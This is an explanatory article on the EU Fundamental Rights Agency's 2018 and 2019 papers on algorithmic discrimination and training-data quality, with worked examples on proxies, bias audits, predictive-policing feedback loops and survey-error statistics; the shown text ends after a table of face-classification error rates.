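# The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's 2018 and 2019 papers on big data, data quality and discrimination by AI

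## What are the two papers, and who wrote them?

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an EU body in Vienna that gives evidence and advice on rights, published two short papers about computer systems that use data to make or support decisions about people. *#BigData: Discrimination in data-supported decision making* (30 May 2018) explains how algorithms can discriminate and suggests possible solutions. *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (11 June 2019) applies ideas about error from survey research to the data from which machine-learning systems derive their rules. Both papers concern situations in which a computer derives a rule from the past records of an employer, an insurer or a welfare office, and the rule is then used to help decide about somebody new. The EU had no law specifically on artificial intelligence (AI) at the time, and the European Commission did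 not propose one until April 2021.

### What FRA can and cannot do

FRA started work on 1 March 2007 under Council Regulation 168/2007. It replaced the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, which had operated in Vienna since 1997, and its wider mandate covered all fundamental rights. Molnár (2026), in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*, describes three functions: research and data collection, advice to EU institutions and to Member States when they implement EU law, and communication with the public about rights.

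FRA does not handle complaints from individuals and cannot enforce anything. As Molnár explains, its founding regulation also bars it from ruling on whether an act of an EU institution is lawful, which is for the Court of Justice, and from determining whether a Member State has breached EU law, which the Commission pursues through infringement proceedings. FRA can publish a legal opinion on a legislative proposal when an EU institution asks for one, and it can publish thematic advice on its own initiative. The 2018 and 2019 papers therefore did not require any company or public authority to act.

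Pollicino and Monti (2026), in *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation*, compared FRA's publications on AI with the EU's AI Act of 2024 and found that the two agree on several points, although the Act cites none of FRA's reports. They describe FRA's influence on the Act as indirect. They relied on official documents and did no interviews, and the similarities alone can't show how much FRA contributed, because many other bodies were asking for similar things. Article 67 of the Act also gives FRA a formal advisory role, as a permanent member of its advisory forum.

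FRA started from binding law because of its remit. In 2018 and 2019 much of the public discussion of AI was about ethics, and companies and expert groups were drawing up voluntary principles. FRA objected in the 2019 paper that there was already "a human rights framework setting binding legal obligations around AI", and that any evaluation of the technology should begin there. By this it meant the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), the EU's binding list of rights, together with the case law on it. If an office refuses someone a service because of an algorithm's output, a voluntary code might recommend that the office explain its decision, but Article 47 of the Charter gives the person a right to an effective remedy. FRA reasoned that nobody can use that right without information on how the algorithm works.

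The Charter binds EU institutions, and Member States when they implement EU law. Pollicino and Monti point out that applying it between private parties is more complicated, because not every Charter right has direct effect there. For a private insurer or advertiser, these obligations come mostly from ordinary legislation, such as data-protection and equality law. FRA's argument from the Charter is therefore most straightforward when a public body uses the algorithm.

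### How the papers came about

FRA says on its project page *Artificial intelligence, big data and fundamental rights* that it began working on AI and big data in 2017, though Pollicino and Monti count its AI studies only from 2019. In February 2018 it held an expert meeting with people from universities, business, non-governmental organisations and policy-making, and it published the 2018 paper three months later.

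On 20 September 2018 the agency published a condensed "In Brief" version for a wider audience, *Big data, algorithms and discrimination* (2018). It lists consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits of automated decisions and recommends four steps: checking the quality of the data that go into an algorithm, being open about data, code and logic, assessing the effects on fundamental rights, and involving experts from several disciplines in oversight. The 2019 paper covers the first step, data quality, in detail.

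By then the phrase had become common in official documents. The European Council, made up of the Member States' heads of state or government, concluded on 28 June 2018 that high-quality data are essential for developing AI. In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, published ethics guidelines that included data governance among the requirements for trustworthy AI. FRA complained that such calls often came without any guidance on what "high-quality data" meant.

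FRA's larger research project, on AI and fundamental rights, came after these two papers, though FRA announced it in a box in the 2019 paper. It consisted mainly of interviews and case studies with public authorities and businesses in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. FRA published the main results in December 2020 as *Getting the future right*. It did not yet have these findings on how organisations used AI when it issued the two earlier papers, and the 2019 paper relies on legal reasoning, other people's studies and official statistics. FRA has continued to work on the subject, and its publication list, *Artificial intelligence and big data*, includes a report of 30 September 2026 on police use of remote biometric identification, which picks out one person in a crowd from a camera scan.

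### The people behind them

FRA issued both papers in the agency's name, and the 2019 paper identifies no individual author. Two FRA officials nevertheless belong in the story.

Joanna Goodey was FRA's head of research. Around 2019 she was also a member of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to *Joanna Goodey*, a speaker's biography from an OECD conference. FRA's project page describes the agency as assigned to the group, so she presumably represented FRA there. She is a criminologist who lectured at Sheffield and Leeds in the 1990s and wrote a textbook on victims of crime. FRA now lists her as head of its Justice, Digital and Migration Unit and includes research methods, including surveys, among her areas of expertise.

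David Reichel joined FRA in 2014 from the research department of the International Centre for Migration Policy Development. *David Reichel*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), lists him as responsible for managing FRA's work on AI. According to a 2025 biography from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF), he coordinated and co-authored several of the agency's AI reports. The biography names the 2020 and 2022 reports but does not mention the 2018 and 2019 papers. Reichel (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte und Demokratie*, slides for a talk that March, gives his current post as head of the Data and Digital Sector, which is part of Goodey's unit.

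Both had a background in social research, which fits a paper that applies survey statisticians' habits to machine learning but doesn't show who drafted what. Reichel has made the argument about binding rights under his own name. In *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, his slides for a talk in Luxembourg, Reichel (2024) presents ethics alongside rights-based approaches and stresses that fundamental and human rights are legal obligations.

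### Algorithms, big data and supervised learning

FRA's "In Brief" version defines an algorithm as a sequence of commands that allows a computer to take inputs and produce outputs. In a tax calculator, for example, a programmer writes every step. In machine learning, people still write the learning procedure, but that procedure derives the rule for deciding cases from examples, so nobody needs to write the rule by hand. FRA cautioned that "AI" does not refer to one thing, and wrote that most discussion of AI was about the growing automation of tasks through machine learning and automated decision-making.

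FRA uses "big data" to mean the collection, analysis and use of vast amounts of data, ever faster and often through the internet and smartphones. Using figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, FRA reported that at the beginning of 2018 more than one in ten EU businesses with at least ten employees analysed big data, and one in three of those with 250 or more. Of the businesses that did, 49% used location data from portable devices and 45% used data from social media. Hardly any of this data is created to judge a person's creditworthiness or fitness for a job, which is one reason its quality is in question.

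In its 2019 paper, FRA concentrated on supervised machine learning, in which the examples already include the answer. It illustrated this with a system that estimates people's incomes. The developer starts with training data, the examples from which the system derives its rules. The data for each internet user include features, the information the system uses to make a prediction, such as what the person reads online and which smartphone they bought. The data also include a label, the outcome the system learns to predict. Here the label is the person's income, which the developer might know from a survey of internet users. The algorithm looks for correlations between features and labels and turns them into rules.

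The developer then uses the system on a new person whose income nobody has recorded. This person reads business news and has just bought the newest smartphone. The system infers the label "high income" from these two features.

The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is one person's features and each y is that person's label. The learning procedure selects a function f such that f(xᵢ) is close to yᵢ across the examples. For a new person with features x, the system returns f(x). Developers built the system because that person's y is unknown, so they have nothing to compare f(x) with. They can test f beforehand on other examples whose labels they know, but FRA warned that once a model is in use, it is not always easy to verify its success or the damage it may do.

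The inferred label is thus a statistical guess about an individual, based on how other people's phones and reading habits correlated with their incomes. Owning the phone doesn't cause a high income, so the guess is reliable only to the extent that the same correlation holds for the new person. A student who saved up for the phone will get the same label as a banker with the same reading habits. FRA noted a continuing debate over whether data-protection law covers inferred labels. If it does not, the person has no right under that law to see the "high income" label, correct it or have it deleted.

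### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination in the legal sense involves a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability that the law does not allow as a basis for unjustified unequal treatment. Sorting people by income, as lenders do every day, is not in itself unlawful. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination in general, and EU equality directives define two forms of it.

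Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A lender that programmed its system to reject women would be discriminating directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies the rule cannot show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This could happen if the lender used the income system above and gave its best terms to anyone labelled "high income". The system does not use sex or age as features, but if older applicants with good incomes seldom buy the newest phone, it will tend to underestimate their incomes, and they will pay more for credit than younger people who earn the same. The lender need not have intended this. The legal dispute would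 then be about justification, and the lender would struggle to show that a system that misjudges one age group in particular is an appropriate means.

The European Parliament addressed this group-level effect in its resolution on big data. According to a summary on the legislative tracking site Parltrack, Parliament named "indirect discrimination against groups of people with similar characteristics" as a possible result, and was particularly concerned about access to education and employment.

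### What each paper covers

The 2018 paper covers only discrimination because, FRA said, technological developments affect this area of rights particularly strongly. FRA intended the paper to contribute to understanding the challenges.

The 2019 paper covers more rights than the 2018 paper, among them privacy, a fair trial and good administration, but it examines only one possible technical cause of harm, poor data. FRA analysed this under two headings from survey research, errors of measurement and errors of representation. The issues the paper raises arise mainly with data about people, which are only part of the data that AI systems use. The paper describes supervised learning, which is explained above. FRA thought that the discussion would apply similarly to unsupervised learning, where there are no labels and the system forms its own categories. It left aside reinforcement learning,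 in which a system improves through trial and error.

FRA also said that it aimed to help readers recognise and avoid bad data, not to teach developers how to use good data. It expected its readers to be people in policy, business and public administration as much as engineers. FRA did not present clean data as a sufficient safeguard. It considered how an algorithm works internally and how well it predicts "equally important", and said that evaluating the training data should be one part of a broader assessment.

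## How can a decision based on data discriminate?

A lender has to use the records of earlier applicants to predict whether a new one will repay. FRA began the 2018 paper with predictions like this, then discussed how computers "learn to discriminate". It then covered how to detect and prevent discrimination, and the issues involved: auditing and repairing algorithms, the lack of information on protected characteristics, and feedback loops.

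FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a longer study with its own experiments, repeats a main point of the 2018 paper, that algorithms are only as good as the data people feed them. If the data are outdated, incorrect, incomplete or poorly selected, the results will be questionable too. But accurate data can also lead to discrimination. A lender's files may correctly record which applicants its loan officers approved, but if the officers were prejudiced, a supervised-learning system trained on those files will still treat their decisions as the right answers. A report written in 2018 for the anti-discrimination department of the Council of Europe (2025) likewise gives learning from biased human decisions as one way AI can have discriminatory effects.

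### Past decisions and proxies

In this invented example, a town has 500 loan applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and the two groups repay equally well. Past loan officers nevertheless approved 70% of A and 50% of B in each of the town's two postcodes.

| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Past approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode X | 100 | 400 | 70 + 200 = 270 of 500 (54%) |
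| Postcode Y | 400 | 100 | 280 + 50 = 330 of 500 (66%) |

The lender now automates its loan decisions. To make the decisions fair, it deletes everyone's group from the data and keeps only the postcode as a feature and the officers' decision as the label. It then approves applicants only from postcodes where the officers approved more than 60% of applicants. Everyone in Y gets a loan and nobody in X does, so the lender accepts 400 of the 500 applicants from A (80%) and 100 of the 500 from B (20%). The gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points under the officers to 60, even though the system's data doesn't include anyone's group.

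The label is part of the problem because it records what officers thought of applicants rather than whether the applicants repaid. The cut-off made things worse by turning a 12-point difference between postcodes into an all-or-nothing outcome. The postcode also acts as a proxy for the group. FRA gave shoe size as a proxy for gender and names as a proxy for ethnic origin, and warned that the number of proxies is potentially limitless. If the lender replaces the postcode with, say, the applicant's school, the same pattern may return.

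Bias of this sort is not always legally discrimination. FRA doubted that a music service ordering songs differently for men and women would count as less favourable treatment, but refusing a loan plainly does. Because the lender used a proxy, this would normally be indirect discrimination. A rejected applicant from B would first have to establish a presumption of discrimination, and could use statistics to do so. FRA thought it clear that a rule disadvantaging 85% or 90% of users of a particular ethnicity would be enough, but there is no general threshold. The lender in the illustration turns away 80% of B and 20% of A. If a court accepted those figures as establishing a presumption, the lender could hardly justify its rule, since both groups repay equally well.

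### Auditing and repairing an algorithm

An audit compares a system's results for different groups. The lender's auditor would compare both acceptance rates and mistakes. If repayment doesn't vary by postcode either, the lender is rejecting 80% of the reliable borrowers in B and 20% of those in A. To see this, the auditor has to check the system's decisions against repayment, because checking them against the officers' old decisions would treat the officers' prejudice as correct.

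A repair can change the data, the rule or the final decisions. The lender could train the system on repayment instead of approval, and the postcode would then no longer help predict the outcome. If the lender had money for only 500 loans, it could draw lots for 250 in each postcode. On average, 50 people from A and 200 from B would get loans in X, and 200 from A and 50 from B in Y. Each group would get 250 loans, with no loss in repayments. Few real lenders would find a repair this easy. Where recorded repayment differs between groups, a repair may reduce accuracy, and people will disagree about which measure of fairness to equalise. FRA noted that the appropriate measure arguably always depends on the context.

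An auditor can also test a system by changing only the information about a protected characteristic and seeing whether the output changes. FRA's 2022 study did this with systems that detect offensive speech online. A consortium of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir carried out the research, which FRA designed. Most commercial systems are proprietary, so the team built nine of its own, three each in English, German and Italian. It trained them on social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not, including more than 90,000 from Twitter in English and about 108,000 from Facebook and Twitter in Italian.

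For each language, the simplest model used the words in a post but not their order. Another used word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings by similar numbers. The most advanced was adapted from a BERT-type language model, already trained on a large body of text, that takes neighbouring words into account.

The team then invented test sentences such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]" and filled the gap with terms for different groups. This gave over 7,300 sentences in English and about twice as many in each of the other languages, where nouns have feminine and masculine forms. The researchers judged which sentences were offensive and compared their judgements with more than 110,000 model predictions. They measured the share of harmless sentences that a model flagged (false positives) and the share of offensive ones that it missed (false negatives).

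On average, the English models flagged as offensive 60% of the harmless sentences that contained terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". They flagged very few of those with terms for groups such as Christians and Buddhists. The average predicted probability of being offensive was 5% for "I am Christian" and 72% for "I am Muslim". The Italian models flagged between 66% and 85% of harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians.

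The English models missed about 11–20% of offensive sentences that mentioned Muslims, gay people or Jews, but around half of those about most other groups. So a platform that relied on such a model would tend to delete harmless posts in which Muslims mention their religion, and would leave up much of the abuse aimed at, for instance, Eritreans.

"Muslim" appeared disproportionately often in posts that people had labelled offensive, possibly because whoever collected the posts had been searching for anti-Muslim hatred, and the simplest models treated the word itself as a sign of offence. This is good evidence that a system can pick up bias from its labels. Bias can also come from earlier training. The simplest English model gave "I am Jewish" a 9% probability of being offensive, while the one built on a pre-trained language model gave it 86%. The second model had evidently learned the association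 from text that other people had used to pre-train it, so a developer who checked only their own training data would have missed it.

FRA also found a possible proxy in the way people write. The simplest English model wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless posts least likely to be in African American English and 6.2% of those most likely to be. For the most advanced model, the figures were 3.3% and 5.6%. Neither model was given any information about who wrote the posts. FRA did not have it either, and dialect is hard to identify in short texts, so the study could not establish whether the models were biased against Black authors.

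The experiment shows that changing only the word for a group can drastically change the result. The percentages come from FRA's own models and invented sentences, so they are not error rates for Facebook's filters or for the far larger language models of 2026. The team could also find bias only against groups it had thought to include. A wrong flag does not always harm someone, since a human moderator may check the post before deleting it.

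### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

FRA could run most of its speech tests without personal data about the people concerned, because the sentences were invented and the text identified the group. In the lender's case, changing the postcode on an application will show that postcodes affect the decision, but not that the rule shuts out group B. To show that, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, but the lender, trying to be fair, deleted this information.

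FRA pointed out in 2018 that detecting and reducing discrimination may require data on protected characteristics, and that anyone collecting such data must comply with data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had started to apply five days before the paper came out. Its Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The broadest exceptions are explicit consent and substantial public interest based on EU or national law. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias on those grounds is legally easier. But the GDPR does not specifically mention bias detection as a reason for using data on ethnic origin, and FRA still considered the legal position unclear in 2022.

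An auditor can get around this by estimating each group's approval rate. Suppose the auditor in the illustration knows only that 80% of applicants in X belong to B and 80% in Y belong to A, and applies each postcode's approval rate to both groups. The estimate for the automated rule is exactly right, at 80% for A and 20% for B, because the postcode alone decides. For the old officers, the estimate is 63.6% for A and 56.4% for B, when the true figures were 70% and 50%. It misses most of the officers' discrimination because they discriminated within each postcode. An auditor who relies on a proxy can therefore miss much of the discrimination by people but detect all of it in a system that uses the same proxy.

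Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act exceptionally allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies or bodies that develop these systems or have them developed. While the Act was still a proposal, FRA supported such a provision but wanted strict safeguards, for example on storage and access. It also suggested guidance on the use of proxies and on which protected grounds to cover.

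The EU has since widened the provision. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities raised the use of sensitive data for bias detection as one of their key concerns, according to Mondaq. The legislators then restored the standard of strict necessity, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the changes entered into force on 27 July.

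The rule is now in a new Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out its conditions. The provider must be unable to achieve the same aim with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect them with state-of-the-art security and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The amendment extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, including systems that are not high-risk, and to the organisations that use them ("deployers").

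EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by a network of digital-rights groups, objects that bias detection should not become a reason to treat highly sensitive data as a normal part of AI systems. The worry is reasonable, because a list of applicants' ethnic origins is dangerous if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. But the lender's deletion of that information did not protect group B. The strict conditions are a sensible compromise, but Article 4a's permission to process the data doesn't help organisations that don't have them. A lender that never asked about ethnic origin would have to start asking, and applicants may not want to tell a lender that has just turned them down.

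### Feedback loops

Automation can also damage the evidence needed to audit or repair a system later. Once the lender approves only postcode Y, its next repayment records will cover 400 people from A, 100 from B and nobody from X, so they cannot show that some people in X would have repaid. FRA made the same point about credit scoring, where a lender learns about repayment only from the people it accepted. A feedback loop arises when operators update a system using data that its own outputs have influenced.

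FRA's 2022 study examined such loops in a simulation of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and the police send patrols accordingly. The mechanism needs only a little algebra. For district i, let Ωᵢ be the true amount of crime, αᵢ the share that victims and witnesses report, βᵢ the district's share of patrols and Vᵢ the observability of crime, meaning how readily patrols detect it. In a simplified version of FRA's set-up, recorded crime is

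Rᵢ = Ωᵢ(αᵢ + Vᵢβᵢ),

and the police distribute the next round of patrols in proportion to R.

Suppose that nobody reports crime (α = 0) and that observability is the same in two districts. Each round then multiplies the ratio of patrols, β₁/β₂, by the ratio of crime, Ω₁/Ω₂. If crime is equal, an unfair initial split of 20 to 80 persists. If district 1 has 10% more crime, the ratio of patrols grows by 10% each round. After 24 rounds from an equal start, district 1 has 91% of the patrols but only 52% of the crime. Reports from the public slow this growth because they reach the police whether or not a patrol is there.

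FRA ran this kind of process on artificial data. It assumed that the police record only a third of all crimes and that a patrol's visit makes detection five times as likely. With equal crime in the two districts and patrols sent in proportion to recorded crime, the 20–80 split persisted, as expected from the algebra. When the team replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, district 2 had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Even from an equal start, the method amplified random noise until every patrol went to one district. In ten runs, the patrols ended up in district 1 five times and district 2 five times, after between 75 and more than 400 weeks.

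According to the study's technical annex, the loops come from the design of the system, and machine learning speeds them up. This is a better account than FRA's claim in one passage that machine learning alone causes them. That claim is too strong because FRA's own results include runaway loops under the proportional rule when crime differed between districts and few people reported it.

A more realistic simulation used 25 neighbourhoods and an "earthquake" model, which assumes that one crime raises the risk of others nearby, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. The police sent five times as many patrols to the predicted hotspots as elsewhere. All neighbourhoods had the same true crime rate, but five had higher rates in the historical records. After a simulated year, the model predicted even more crime in those five and less in the rest. Even when the team gave the model accurate historical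 data, it came to overestimate crime in the top neighbourhoods. The same happened in a simulation of 138 districts based on Berlin's 2019 car-theft statistics.

That result supports the 2018 paper's concern about feedback loops. It also qualifies the maxim that algorithms are only as good as their data, because the system went wrong even though its initial data were correct. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues used synthetic crime records in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* and similarly concluded that the choice of model can create a biased loop even without biased data.

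Cleaning the historical records was not a very effective fix in FRA's simulations. Regularisation, which mathematically limits extreme predictions, had some success. So did higher crime reporting rates, as long as they did not differ too much between districts. When one district's reporting rate was more than twice another's and their actual crime levels were nearly equal, the district with less crime could end up with most of the patrols. FRA also discussed downsampling, in which the police give some recorded crimes a lower chance of entering the data, to offset the additional crimes detected through extra patrols.

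A simulation can show that certain assumptions lead to a feedback loop, but not how often those assumptions hold in real police forces. FRA's simulation did not include commanders, who might notice that one district was getting every patrol. It also left out residents' ethnic origin, so it showed misdirected policing, which becomes discrimination only if the over-policed districts are home mainly to a particular group.

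A police force that abandoned predictive software and went back to its old crime maps could keep much the same feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which modelled Baltimore, found feedback-loop bias in predictive policing and similar problems in ordinary hot-spot policing, where officers concentrate on places with many past crimes.

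## What is poor-quality data, and how does it lead to wrong or unfair results?

Police records that reflect patrols as well as crime are an example of poor-quality data. In the 2019 paper, FRA sorted such problems into two kinds of error. Measurement error means that the data don't capture what their users want to know, and representation error means that they don't properly cover the people the system will be used on. Survey researchers group both under the "total survey error" framework, and FRA's central proposal was to use this framework to judge training data.

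FRA adopted a definition of data quality as "fit for purpose", so a dataset can be good for one use and bad for another. One of its examples was a collection of about 200,000 emails between employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Developers often train systems on these emails. They may be adequate for building a spam filter, but they contain gender bias, which would matter in a system that judges how well people write to their colleagues. FRA expected such reuse of existing data to be common, because organisations adopt machine learning to save money and copyright often prevents them from using other data. The people who analyse reused data had no part in producing them.

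Data-protection law covers only a small part of this problem. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but FRA noted that lawyers usually take this to mean correct facts about one individual, such as their age. Under that reading, a dataset with hardly any older people in it is not a problem as long as every age in it is right.

### Measurement error

A lender cannot observe creditworthiness directly, so it might use income as a sign of it. FRA distinguished between the accuracy of the income figure, which may depend on whether it comes from the applicant or the tax authorities, and how well income indicates creditworthiness. Even accurate income figures can mislead the lender, because a well-paid applicant may be deep in debt and a pensioner with a small income may never have missed a payment.

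A "good employee" is even harder to measure. FRA asked whether it would be someone who is rarely late. An employer might well choose punctuality because the time clock already records it, and so in effect define a good employee as a punctual one, perhaps without ever discussing it. A system trained on those records will favour applicants who resemble the punctual staff and mark down others, such as an excellent engineer who arrives late because they take a child to school every morning.

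FRA's third example was a dataset that lacks people's country of origin and uses their nationality instead. Suppose that 1,000 residents of a town came from abroad and 400 of them have since become citizens. The dataset will show only 600 immigrants. The missing 400 have probably lived in the country longer than the rest, and if they also earn more, leaving them out will make the dataset understate what immigrants earn.

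Labels can be wrong too. People often have to look at each picture or text and record what it shows, and FRA warned of errors in this work, especially where nobody checks its quality. The usual check is to give the same item to several people and compare their answers. This exposes careless labelling, but labellers who all share a prejudice will agree with one another and pass the check.

### Representation error

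A voice recognition system trained mainly on men's voices may work badly for women, even if every recording is clear and every transcript correct. Statisticians try to prevent such gaps through random selection. In the simplest version, everyone in the population has the same chance of being chosen, and a fairly small sample is then enough to represent the population. Data from the internet are rarely selected this way. Even a well-drawn random sample can be skewed, because some people refuse to take part.

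FRA also counted outdated data as a representation error. A model built on the people who used an online portal two years ago may not suit those who use it now. A dataset that includes everybody can still be incomplete. Tax records, for instance, don't show every form of income, and some app users will have opted out of having their data reused.

The paper's legal example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016. At sentencing, a court had referred to a report with scores that estimated Eric Loomis's risk of reoffending. A company's proprietary algorithm had produced the scores, and one of Loomis's objections was that nobody had tested it on Wisconsin's population. The Supreme Court found no violation of his right to due process, but ruled that such reports must disclose the software's limitations, including that it compares defendants with a national sample.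 It added that the software needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Loomis identified a possible representation error, but the case did not establish that the scores were wrong for people in Wisconsin. Their accuracy there depends on whether the features predict reoffending in Wisconsin as they do nationally. FRA said more generally that results will be wrong more often where the training data cover a different group and "the correlations between the features and labels are different".

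Proportionate coverage is useful, but it can leave a minority with a rule that suits the majority. The income system from the start of the 2019 paper can illustrate this. Suppose that 80% of people who own the newest smartphone have high incomes in country A, but only 40% in country B, where most buyers pay in instalments. If a fifth of the phone owners in the training data live in B, 72% of all owners have high incomes. A system that knows only about the phone will label every owner "high income", and it will be wrong about 60% of the owners in B. Even if owners from B made up half the data, 60% of all owners would have high incomes and the system would keep the same rule. To correct this, the system also needs a feature that distinguishes the two countries.

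### Who is missing from the internet?

FRA used Eurostat's figures on internet access to show how large representation errors might be. In the EU, 89% of households had internet access at the beginning of 2018. The share was 98% among the richest quarter of households and 74% among the poorest quarter, and it ranged from 72% in Bulgaria to 98% in the Netherlands. About 11% of individuals had never used the internet, but this rose to 27% among those aged 55 to 74 and 30% among women with little formal education. Only 56% of individuals used social networks, compared with 88% of people aged 16 to 24.

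Imagine a dataset with one record from every connected household. The poorest quarter would supply 74% of its 25 households in every hundred, or 18.5, out of 89 connected households in all. It would therefore make up about 21% of the dataset instead of 25%. That is a modest shortfall, and whether it does any harm depends on how the missing households differ from the others. For an average, the error is

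share missing × (average of those included − average of those missing).

Suppose that 10% of connected households and 30% of unconnected ones are behind with their energy bills. The true figure for all households is 12.2%, but the dataset gives 10%. A council that used these data to plan support would allow for too few households and miss those most likely to need it. If both groups had the same rate of arrears, the gap in coverage would not affect the estimate.

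The gap has since narrowed. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *How Europeans use internet*, 94% of EU households had access in 2025. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2025) put the lowest national rate at 88%, in Croatia, and found that 4% of individuals had not used the internet all year. The EU figures no longer include the United Kingdom, so the comparison with 2018 is not exact.

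Some groups of Europeans are more likely than others to be offline. Eurofound's *Narrowing the digital divide* (2025) found that access remained a problem for low-income households, older people and those with less education. In 2022, 7.6% of people at risk of poverty could not afford a connection, according to Euronews' *Millions in the EU still unable to afford internet* (2023), and in Romania one in four could not. Luxtoday's *80% of people with disabilities have used the internet in 2024* (2025) reported that 82.3% of people with severe disabilities had gone online within a year, compared with 95.2% of people without disabilities.

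Far more people now don't use social media than lack internet access. Eurostat found that 67% of individuals used social networks in 2025, so a third did not. If non-users differed from users by 20 percentage points on some question, an estimate based only on users would be off by more than six points. Users also contribute very unequal amounts of data, since someone who posts all day leaves far more than someone who only reads.

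FRA's case study describes who could be in data from the internet. It does not describe any actual training dataset, and the agency acknowledged that little information existed about which data companies used for which applications. The agency also pointed out that covering the whole population matters less for an online service that deals only with its own users.

### Why more data may not help

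FRA connected the two errors with reliability and validity, which social scientists use to judge measurements. A measurement is reliable if it gives stable results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If loan applicants misremember their incomes, some too high and some too low, the figures are unreliable, but the average over thousands of applicants may be almost right. If tax records leave out cash earnings, the figures are too low. Statisticians call the scatter in the first example variance and the consistent error in the second bias. Collecting more data reduces the effect of variance on an average but doesn't remove bias.

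Good average results are less reassuring for a lender than for a statistician, because a lender decides about one applicant at a time. FRA similarly observed that official statistics describe populations, while machine learning mostly predicts something about a single person or company.

For a more exact account of size and quality, FRA cited the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that the difference between the average in a dataset and the average in the population is always

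error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of people in the dataset. The standard deviation σ measures how much the outcome varies from person to person, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the dataset. This correlation is zero if the people included are just like those left out, and random sampling keeps it very close to zero.

For example, the owner of a shopping app used by half of a city's 1,000,000 adults might want to know what share of all the adults have a car. Among users 52.5% do, and among everyone else 47.5%, so the true figure is 50%. The correlation between using the app and having a car is only 0.05. The square root of the ratio of missing to included people is 1, because the two groups are the same size, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome split evenly is 0.5. The error is therefore 0.05 × 1 ×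 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people typically has the same error, 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so the app's data on half a million people are about as accurate as that sample.

The app's owner may not notice this error, because the textbook margin of error for a random sample of 500,000 is about 0.14 percentage points, which makes the estimate of 52.5% look extremely precise. In a city a hundred times larger, with the same correlation and the same share of users, the error would still be 2.5 points, but the calculated margin would be ten times smaller. Meng warns that more data can in this way make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

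Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The identity is exact, but analysts can seldom calculate ρ because they don't know the outcomes of the people they missed. They can find out after an election, but a company that scrapes social media usually can't. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are correct, so it covers representation error but not measurement error. It applies to averages, and Meng left predictions about individuals, which he considered harder, for a later paper. The formula supports FRA's claim that volume is no substitute for quality, but nobody can use it to calculate how often a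 hiring system will misjudge an applicant.

### Is biased AI mainly a data problem?

FRA listed several systems that had produced biased results and attributed those results "mainly" to the systems' training data. This explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

One example was a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after finding that it favoured men. As with the lender's system, the bias may have come from records of past decisions. Another was an online chatbot, presumably Microsoft's Tay of 2016, that became racist within a couple of hours. It picked up the racism from what people wrote to it, but its developers had also chosen to let strangers influence it with too little protection. A third was machine translation. Hungarian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating into English has to choose, and if most engineers in its training text are men, it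 will favour "he" for an engineer. A developer could leave the training text as it is and have the program offer both translations.

FRA also wrote that face recognition systems "worked well for white men, but not for black women". Its source was a study of something slightly different. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's and do not identify anyone. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They classified the faces by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and not by race. The programs made these errors:

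| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

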